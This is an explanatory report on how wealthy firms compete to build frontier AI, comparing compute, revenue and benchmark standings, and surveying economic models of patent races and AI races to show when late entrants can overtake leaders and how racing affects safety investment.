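# Competition among wealthy firms to build advanced AI: whether late entrants can overtake the leaders, and what racing does to safety

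## Who is racing, and what it means to enter late or to overtake

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a small group of companies has competed to build the most capable AI systems. Most people know these firms through their chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each chatbot runs on a model, a very large neural network trained on text, code and images, and the companies compete mostly over whose model can do more. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given date. A frontier model is at or close to that level, and the "public frontier" includes only released models.

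Most of the firms at the frontier are very rich, but not all. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts as frontier developers some poorer organizations whose models compete anyway, such as the leading Chinese labs. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry, and a good part of the public data on this competition comes from it.)

### What it takes to build one

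Compute is the computing power that a firm uses to run experiments, train models and serve users. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computers could draw about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

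If most research spending goes to finding out what works, a late entrant that learns the answer from a publication or a new hire might avoid some of that cost. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge gained by one firm reaches its rivals.

Researchers who have run a large training project are scarce, and they take their know-how with them when they change employers. Much of the raw training text is available to everyone, but firms also need worked examples from specialists, and tasks for models to practice on. Both are expensive to produce. Lots of compute doesn't make up for weak examples. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank OpenAI's newest model first but call it extremely unpleasant to work with. They guess that OpenAI trained it very hard by trial and error, on top of poor example data.

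Firms in the race also have to pay for compute. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute commitments total roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

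A firm probably needs tens of billions of dollars to compete at the frontier for long, but plenty of firms with that much money are not at the frontier. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality, which seems too strong. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put Meta's AI lab not far behind Anthropic in compute, with wide and overlapping error ranges, but Pejic himself lists Meta's models among those that lack clout in the market.

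### Why firms want to be first

The plainest reason to want the lead is revenue. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* attributes OpenAI's early dominance to its first-mover advantage with ChatGPT. But such an advantage may not last, because the same article reports that corporate IT teams are avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch when the ranking changes. Being ahead probably also helps a company hire researchers, who like to work on the strongest models, and having many users helps it find where its model fails, though both effects are hard to measure.

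Some people in the industry also believe that the first very advanced system would decide the contest. The usual argument is based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A firm that achieved this first would improve faster than its rivals, so its lead would grow. On Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

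Many others in the industry told Axios that several labs can and should win. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they are fine with others taking the lead. Siegler is a little suspicious, because this is easy to say when you are not at the frontier, and both companies still have teams trying to get there.

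How much a three-month delay matters depends on whether several firms will share a growing market or the first to arrive will take everything, or at least on which of these the firms believe. In a shared market, second place pays well and the delay loses a firm some sales. Avoiding the delay could be worth almost any price if the first firm takes everything.

### The main firms

The table covers the five American developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates. Its last column relies mainly on two rankings from November 2026. One is the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other is GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks that Kan and colleagues built with outside data suppliers.

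| Firm | Start of frontier work | Where the money comes from | Compute in use, end of 2025 (median estimate, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip) | Standing going into December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Began in 2015; first GPT model in 2018 | ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers, private investors | 1.74 million | GPT-6.2 Astra second on the Intelligence Index, first on GDPx |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind began in 2010 and joined Google in 2014; first Gemini model in 2023 | Google's search advertising and cloud business | 1.58 million | Gemini 4 Carbon third on the Intelligence Index, fifth on GDPx |
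| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff started it in 2021 | Mostly business customers; share sales in November 2026 | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index, second on GDPx |
| Meta | AI lab since 2013; Llama models from 2023; restart in 2025 | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | 1.00 million | Outside the top six on GDPx; competitive on cost per task |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Began in 2023 | Its parent SpaceX, which also rents out data centers | 0.62 million | Outside the top six on GDPx; little weight in the market, according to Pejic |

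Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A late entrant is a firm that starts or restarts serious work on frontier models after others already lead. Meta and xAI are the clear cases. Anthropic is harder to place, because it is six years younger than OpenAI but its founders had helped build OpenAI's models. Google had what Siegler calls a years-long head start, having developed the underlying technology in-house, but it was still unprepared for ChatGPT. Google was never a late entrant, but for part of the period since ChatGPT's release it has been a follower, meaning a firm behind the leader at a given date.

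### Three different leads

People who say that a company "leads in AI" may mean that it has the most capable model, the most revenue or users, or the most compute. A company that leads on one of these measures often doesn't lead on the others.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is large. It may also be growing. Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its own forecast.

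The order changes again when the firms are ranked by users. ChatGPT was about to reach one billion weekly users in July 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Google announced in October that its Gemini app had also passed a billion, but that figure is monthly, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month, most of whom any one weekly count would miss, so a billion weekly users is the larger audience. Anthropic is stronger in sales to businesses. Pejic cites a figure of 55% for its share of what businesses spend on direct access to language models.

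The compute a company owns can differ greatly from the compute it uses. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips of its own design. But it rents much of that capacity to cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range too wide to show whether DeepMind or OpenAI was ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. One of Anthropic's main suppliers is Google, a direct competitor.

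Google also has the steadiest source of money. Its parent, Alphabet, made $40.6 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Huxiu reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the same quarter. Google can therefore afford to trail for a while, while OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to fund it, which is harder after a disappointing model.

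In what follows, "leader" and "overtaking" refer to model capability unless the text says otherwise.

### How to compare capability

The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers one kind of work and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many benchmarks into an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index works roughly like an IQ test. A statistical model uses the scores of many AI models to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then estimates the general ability that best fits each AI model's scores. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

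Small differences on such an index mean little. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a score of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change without any change to the model. Lee's main finding was that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by two points and was well ahead in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, so which firm was ahead depended on what the customer wanted done.

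In late November 2026, rankings disagreed about which model led. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, while GDPx put Astra ahead, 19.3% to 16.4%. On Epoch AI's index the two were level at about 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Assessments of Google also differ. Huxiu writes that Gemini 4 Carbon has caught up with Astra, while Kan and colleagues find Gemini "decisively behind" in nearly every domain they test. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

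A firm that adds safety precautions can fall in a ranking even if its model is no less capable. Fable 5.2 and Astra both run with safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, and a blocked task lowers the score on GDPx. Kan and colleagues suspect that a Google model scored best in biology only because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often.

The second distortion comes from models that outsiders can't test. Siegler describes how both Anthropic and OpenAI held models back during 2026. In November OpenAI published a chart of how well its successive models predict text, where lower scores are better. Parekh reads the scores as about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for an unreleased internal model. Each company measures this on its own data, so the scores can't be used to tell whether OpenAI's unreleased model beats Anthropic's. They do show that the best public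 models lag behind the best internal ones. A firm that delays a release for safety reasons will look like a follower on every public list, however good its internal models are.

### Catching up and overtaking

A follower catches up when it reaches the leader's current level, and overtakes when it is first to reach a higher one. The time lag is the number of months after the leader that a follower reaches the same measured capability. If the leader first reaches score *c* in month *L*(*c*) and the follower in month *F*(*c*), the lag at that score is *F*(*c*) − *L*(*c*). When a follower overtakes the leader, the lag is negative at the new, higher score.

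GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150. A firm that released its first model at 150 in February 2026 was six months behind at that level. It could stay six months behind for years, or cut the lag to two months, and still never lead. Imitation can explain why a firm's lag is short, but not how a firm reaches a level first.

If progress speeds up, a follower's lag can stay the same in months but grow in points. From GPT-5 to the top models of November 2026, the frontier rose by about 24 points in fifteen months, or a bit more than a point and a half a month. At that pace, a six-month lag equals nine or ten points. If progress doubled in speed, the same six-month lag would equal nearly twenty. The index may also understate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the frontier. Developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence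 that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

This report covers two questions. The first is when a late entrant overtakes the leaders rather than just narrowing the gap, and how much this depends on its wealth. The second is whether racing lowers safety investment, meaning the money, compute and staff time a firm spends, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the risk of harm from its models. The concern is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety investment because it expects its rivals to do so.

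Spending totals would not be enough to show what racing does to safety. A firm could double its safety staff while quadrupling everything else, and whether that counts as a cut depends on how fast the dangers are growing. To measure the effect of racing, we would need to know how much the same firm would have spent with no rival close behind. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to come partly from theoretical models and laboratory experiments, as well as from the companies' own records.

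## Economic models of innovation races: when a follower gives up and when it overtakes

Economists have been modeling races between innovating firms since the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. In a typical model, several firms pay for research, the first to succeed collects a prize, and the others get nothing. In some of these models a rich late entrant has a good chance of winning, while in others a firm that starts even a week late does better to stay out. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether earlier work still counts and whether a follower can get in front before the leader reacts.

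### Races without memory

Loury (1979) built one of the earliest of these models in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and its spending determines its hazard rate, the chance of success per unit of time given that it hasn't succeeded yet. A firm with a yearly rate of *x* succeeds within *t* years with probability 1 − e^(−*xt*), so a rate of 0.2 gives it about an 18% chance in the first year. When several firms race, each one's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

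In Loury's model, firms pay everything up front. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had them pay as they go until one wins, which reverses one of the results. An extra rival makes each firm spend less in Loury's model but spend at a faster rate in Lee and Wilde's, as Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure*. Vickers finds it hard to choose between the two models. In both, somebody succeeds sooner when more firms compete.

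Suppose the leader has a yearly rate of 0.2 and works alone for two years before a much richer rival enters with a rate of 0.6. The chance that the leader is still searching when the rival arrives is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If it is, the entrant wins with probability 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 75%. The entrant's overall chance is therefore about 50%, so the two-year head start almost cancels out a threefold advantage in speed. If the entrant's rate were also 0.2, it would win about a third of the time. Even unlimited money could not raise its chance above 67%, because in the remaining cases the leader finishes before the rival enters.

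If the leader hasn't succeeded by the time the entrant arrives, its two years of work give it no advantage, because each firm's chances depend only on what it spends now. This assumption might be reasonable for a company that tests chemicals at random in the hope of finding a drug, but it is a poor description of firms that build each product on the previous one. Vickers concludes that these are "not really models of races at all", since no firm can be ahead.

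### Races in which progress adds up

Suppose instead that the winner is the first firm to complete a fixed amount of work. The leader completes one unit a year. The entrant starts two years late but works 1.5 times as fast, so it has completed 1.5 × (*t* − 2) units *t* years after the leader starts. It catches up when *t* is six.

Whether this helps the entrant depends on how long the project is. If it takes five units, the leader finishes in year five, when the entrant is still half a unit short. If it takes nine, the entrant finishes in year eight and wins by a year. In general, an entrant that is *k* times as fast and *d* years late draws level *kd*/(*k* − 1) years after the leader's start. In this example, an entrant twice as fast would draw level in year four, and one only 10% faster would draw level in year twenty-two.

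A faster entrant therefore always catches up eventually, but going faster takes disproportionately more resources. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) assumes diminishing returns to research effort, because a firm may run short of promising ideas or talented researchers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an AI developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its pace. Gan chose this figure as an illustration rather than estimating it. If it is roughly right, working 1.5 times as fast takes 2.25 times the compute, and three times as fast takes nine times. No company in the race has that large a compute advantage over the other large developers. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, which would make it less than 1.7 times as fast if both put the same share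 into research.

### Why a small lead can be enough

The arithmetic so far applies only if the entrant keeps going. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that an entrant might be better off quitting immediately, even if it is barely behind.

In their simplest model, two firms pay the same yearly cost for research, and each firm's chance of success rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on the project. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile later. A firm working alone would expect to profit overall, but if two firms stayed in the race until one succeeded, each would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier, perhaps by only a week.

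Because the leader is always a week ahead in experience, it is the first to reach the point where it would break even by staying in to the end, even against an active rival. From then on it has no reason to quit. The follower would still expect a loss, so it would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, and since any money the follower spent before quitting would be wasted, it never enters. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. The follower stays out even though, if it competed, its chance of making the discovery would be almost as good as the leader's.

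This result depends on strong assumptions: the prize is too small to support two firms, the follower cannot overtake the leader in experience, and neither firm can bind itself in advance to stay in the race. If the follower could irrevocably commit to continuing, the leader might quit instead. An AI company that signs contracts for tens of billions of dollars of compute is arguably making a similar commitment, although it is weaker than it looks if the company can rent the capacity to someone else.

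In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let firms choose how fast to go. Two players take turns paying to move toward a finish line, and each can see the other's position. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

In this model, whether a player is "far enough ahead" depends on each player's distance to the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. A firm further from the finish can therefore drive out a closer rival, if the rival knows that the firm will outdo any effort the rival could reasonably make.

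Firms in these models never run out of money. They quit when the race becomes a bad investment, so wealth would help a late entrant only indirectly, for example if cheaper funding made it more patient. The models probably understate the value of wealth in AI, since Google can cover the losses from a bad year much more easily than OpenAI can.

When a model includes chance, followers slow down more often than they give up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Economists call the follower's loss of motivation the discouragement effect. Grossman and Shapiro found a similar pattern in a race with two stages, roughly research and then development. A follower that completes the first stage gains only the chance to compete in an expensive, evenly matched second stage, and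 that chance is worth less than half the prize. If it is worth less than the lowest expected cost of completing the first stage, the follower quits. In their simulations across a wide range of costs and prizes, a firm that fell behind never increased its spending.

Real firms don't always behave this way. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind tried harder to innovate. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the Harris and Vickers model, found only limited support for it, because leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close. So it seems that followers can become discouraged, but the models are more useful for identifying when this could happen than for predicting that it will.

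### How a follower gets past

Fudenberg and colleagues describe two things that keep a follower in the race: luck and delayed information.

When a project has several uncertain stages, a follower can overtake the leader by luck. Even if the leader has worked longer on the current stage, the follower can complete it first. The follower then becomes the favorite, and the old leader may drop out. A one-stage lead also matters less when many stages remain. Suppose two firms never quit and are equally fast, so each is equally likely to complete its next stage first. A follower with two stages left wins 25% of the time against a leader with one left. With four stages left against the leader's three, it wins 34% of the time. A follower three times as fast would win 56% of the time even in the shorter race.

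In the version with delayed information, a firm sees its rival's move only after the period ends. Each period, it can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost. If both firms cross the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

In a made-up example, the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1, and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure that the follower had quit, it would take a single step. But then the follower could sprint and draw level, spending 3 for a half chance at the prize, which is worth 5. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent more than it needed to. In equilibrium, both firms therefore choose at random. The leader sprints 40% of the time and otherwise takes one step, while the follower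 sprints 40% of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins 12% of the time and on average makes no profit.

In this model, a follower two steps behind always quits, however large the prize. The gap that a follower can contest also shrinks as the delay in seeing a rival's progress gets shorter. If firms could watch each other continuously, the race would return to the extreme case in which any lead is decisive. Secrecy therefore helps followers, or at least those that are already close. Fudenberg and colleagues model secrecy only as a delay, while later work such as *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) lets firms keep their changing progress private.

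A follower can also try a different technical route. Most of the early models assume that each firm's luck is independent of its rivals' luck. Vickers relaxes this assumption and finds that fewer firms stay active as their uncertainties become more correlated. If a follower copies the leader's method exactly, any obstacle that stops the leader will stop the follower too, so it can succeed first only by speeding up enough to pass the leader. A different method may be worse on average, but it can work when the leader's fails.

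A new method can also make old experience less valuable. In the earlier example, the entrant starts two years late and works 1.5 times as fast as the leader. In year four the leader has completed four units and the entrant three, and the entrant needs two more years to draw level. If a new method then makes half of everyone's past work useless, the gap falls from one unit to half a unit, and the entrant needs only one year. If it makes all past work useless, the head start disappears, and the faster firm is the favorite from that moment. The leader may also be the one that finds the new method.

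### The incumbent's incentive to invest

A firm that already dominates a market has something to lose as well as something to win. Economists disagree about whether this makes it invest more or less than an entrant.

Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent monopolist invests more than a potential entrant. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, and each firm would be worth 40 if a rival entered. The entrant would bid up to 40 for the patent that lets it in. The incumbent would lose 60 if the rival entered, so it can outbid the entrant and keep its monopoly. The same reasoning applies whenever two competing firms together earn less than a monopolist.

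The argument is much weaker if there is more than one way into the market. Vickers considers several patents, any one of which would be enough for the entrant. With the same numbers, the incumbent would have to pay 40 for each of two patents, 80 in all, to protect the 60 it stands to lose, so it does better to let the entrant in. In the simplest standard model of a market with two suppliers, a second patent is enough to make blocking unprofitable. If new openings keep appearing, the incumbent has to pay to block each one.

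The argument that incumbents have less incentive to innovate than entrants goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that a monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profits. If its old product earns 60 and the new one would earn 100, it gains only 40, while an entrant with no old product gains 100. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is clearest for a drastic innovation, one so good that the old product no longer limits what the winner can charge.

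Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, combined this effect with uncertainty about when research will succeed. The incumbent earns its old profits until someone makes the discovery, so it can expect to collect them for longer by investing a little less in research. The entrant has no such incentive to hold back. If the innovation is drastic, the entrant invests more than the incumbent and is more likely to win.

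The entrant's advantage over the incumbent depends on the speed of the race. In one version of Reinganum's model, research costs rise with the square of effort, the discount rate is 10%, and the old product's profits, if they lasted forever, would be worth half as much as the new product's. If research is cheap enough for each firm to expect success in about a year and a half, the entrant wins 51% of the time. If it is ten times as expensive, so that each firm expects to need twelve years or more, the entrant wins 57% of the time. The advantage is smaller in a fast race because a rival is likely to wipe out the old profits soon anyway, so the incumbent gains little by holding back its own research to protect them. In AI, where new models arrive every few months, incumbents probably have little reason to hold back for this purpose.

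The dispute is also about timing. Vickers points out that Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the incumbent commit first, while Reinganum's firms choose at the same time. Gilbert and Newbery also constructed an example with no uncertainty about the research, where both firms choose at the same time and the challenger is more likely to win. An incumbent's advantage thus depends a good deal on whether it can make a believable commitment before the entrant does.

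### Repeated races and the inverted U

Firms in most industries compete over more than one innovation. Vickers models a series of patent races in which each result affects the next race. In the model, one firm can become increasingly dominant when price competition is intense, while the firms can take turns leading when it is milder.

The reason is easiest to see when two firms sell the same product and one has lower costs. If they compete hard on price, the lower-cost firm takes the market by charging just under its rival's cost, so its profit depends on the gap between their costs. Winning the next patent widens the leader's gap. If the follower wins it instead, the follower becomes the lower-cost firm, but by a smaller gap because it started from behind. The leader therefore has more to gain and tends to win again. The exception is a drastic innovation, which is worth the same to both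 firms.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues used data on British firms and their patents to compare whole industries. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. Their explanation is that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, so more competition makes them try harder. But a firm that is well behind has to catch up first, and more competition makes that less attractive if catching up only brings it into a fierce contest with thin profits.

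On this account, competition could push the few developers closest to the AI frontier to spend more while discouraging firms further back. But an average over British industries is weak evidence about any one industry. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that more recent research treats the effect of competition on innovation as dependent on context.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

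Some features of these models match AI development reasonably well.

- New generations arrive repeatedly. A developer that loses one round can win the next, as in Vickers's series of races, and a late entrant can join at the current generation without having built all the earlier ones.
- Progress is uncertain and comes in stages. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments, which suggests that even a leader doesn't know in advance what will work.
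- Rivals can see each other's progress, but only with a delay, because unreleased models stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include this delay in a model of two AI firms, and find that a longer one lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The poor fits are at least as important.

- There is no single finish line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model each firm earns money continuously, and its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. This is closer to a market in which Anthropic and OpenAI both reported billions of dollars of revenue for the same quarter. The main exception would be recursive self-improvement, and a firm that expects it may behave as if there were a finish line.
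- It's unclear whether the market has room for only one firm. If several can make money, a small lead gives the others no reason to quit. Current losses don't settle this, because investors are paying for a market that they expect to be much larger.
- Knowledge doesn't stay inside the firm that produced it. Gan considers an ideal case in which every AI developer publishes its findings at once, and in that case nobody can get ahead. Real developers publish only some of what they learn, and late. Models without these spillovers make catching up look harder than it is.
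- Winning doesn't bring an exclusive right to sell advanced AI. Gilbert notes that where patents are weak, a head start from secrecy may be the inventor's main advantage. That leaves more for the firm in second place and makes being first less valuable.
- Research never causes harm in the patent-race models of the 1970s and 1980s. A firm can lose its investment, but it can't cause a disaster that also ruins its rivals, which is the possibility that Fudenberg and Koh add.

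## Models of AI races: how rivals, resources and position affect safety

A patent-race model that includes harm must specify how a firm can gain speed by accepting more risk and who suffers when things go wrong. Most of the AI-race models assume shared risk, where a disaster harms every competitor, whoever caused it, rather than private risk, which harms only the firm that took it.

### A leader with a rival close behind

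*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much of the later work cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

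Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is probably mostly commercial, so it should be lower if they expect to share a large market than if they expect the winner to take everything.

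Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Its chance of success is then at most *s* − *D*, and so is its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

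The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least *e*.

With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, which is better for the second team than the 0.25 it would get by holding back. When the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

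A late entrant that closes the gap therefore makes the leader less careful, even if the leader still wins. An entrant in third place or lower has no effect, because only the second team limits how careful the leader can be. Risk is highest when the top two are level, since neither then takes any precautions. If the entrant passes the leader and pulls away, safety recovers. The model covers a single contest, so it's a stretch to treat these cases as stages of one race, but it suggests that a late entrant reduces safety most if it draws level with the leader and stays there.

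The extreme numbers depend on how easily a team can trade safety for capability. In the model, a team that is 0.05 behind can always catch up by giving up 0.05 of safety. An AI company that skips a month of testing may release its system a month earlier, but this won't help much if it doesn't know how to train a better one. Armstrong and colleagues allow for this by varying the spread of capabilities. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and risk always falls as *μ* rises.

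They also found that teams take more risks when they know more. Putting *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close, so it chooses a safety level that suits the average case. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. With *n* teams, a team of capability *c* in this second situation chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

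More teams usually mean more risk, but if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the most capable of five than of two.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In the previous model, capability is a matter of luck, so money has no direct role. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be first. Safety spending delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that also harms the firms that lose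 the race.

In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend a larger share of it on speed. AGI arrives sooner, even though total resources are unchanged, and is more likely to end in doom when it does arrive.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, rather than gain, but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

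A made-up example shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 100, doom is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 20% whoever wins. With *n* equally fast firms, each has an expected payoff of 80/*n* − 20. With three firms, each expects a gain of about 7, but with five, each expects a loss of 4. A firm that quit would expect a loss of 20, because the other four would carry on and it could no longer win. So all five stay in, although they would all be better off if nobody built AGI. The critical number here is four, where the expected payoff is zero. In the actual model, the chance of doom also rises with the number of firms.

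Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. It can also reduce the risk of doom if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain.

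A rich late entrant adds a competitor and may add resources, two changes that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study separately. If it mostly outbids other firms for the same scarce chips and researchers, the firms are roughly dividing a fixed pool of resources. If it uses advertising profits to pay for new chip factories and power plants, the industry's total resources also grow. In the model, the extra competitor is bad for safety. The effect of the extra money depends on whether the real market is above or below the critical number, which nobody knows.

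Adding a competitor need not be harmful if its rivals believe it will be cautious. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should cause its rivals to slow down too, which could leave them all better off. A government project that puts safety before speed could have the same effect.

### When a leader would wait

In both of these models, firms make their choices once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum that is the same for both. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe to have, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no risk while both firms are at or below this threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and the risk tends to grow as a firm moves further above it.

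Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Several AI executives endorsed the idea in September 2026. In this model, firms pace by advancing along the threshold.

Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 40% a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers it by 30% a year. Suppose also that the threshold moves at half that speed and the hazard rate is the same everywhere above it. These numbers are made up, but they give simple cutoffs.

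- If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains half of 40% and loses half of 30%, so its profit grows 5 percentage points faster. When the hazard is below 5% a year, this extra growth is worth more than the safety. Either firm would abandon an agreement to pace.
- If a leader on the threshold slows down while its follower keeps racing, the leader gives up half of 40%, or 20 points of growth a year. When the hazard is above 20%, it slows down anyway, at least until the follower draws level.
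- Between 5% and 20%, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both prefer pacing together to racing together. But a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

In general, let *α* be the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, *β* the loss from its rival's progress, and *g* the speed of the threshold as a fraction of full speed. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", a constant rate that gives racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, making pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. Patience also favors pacing, because much of the danger from a race comes later.

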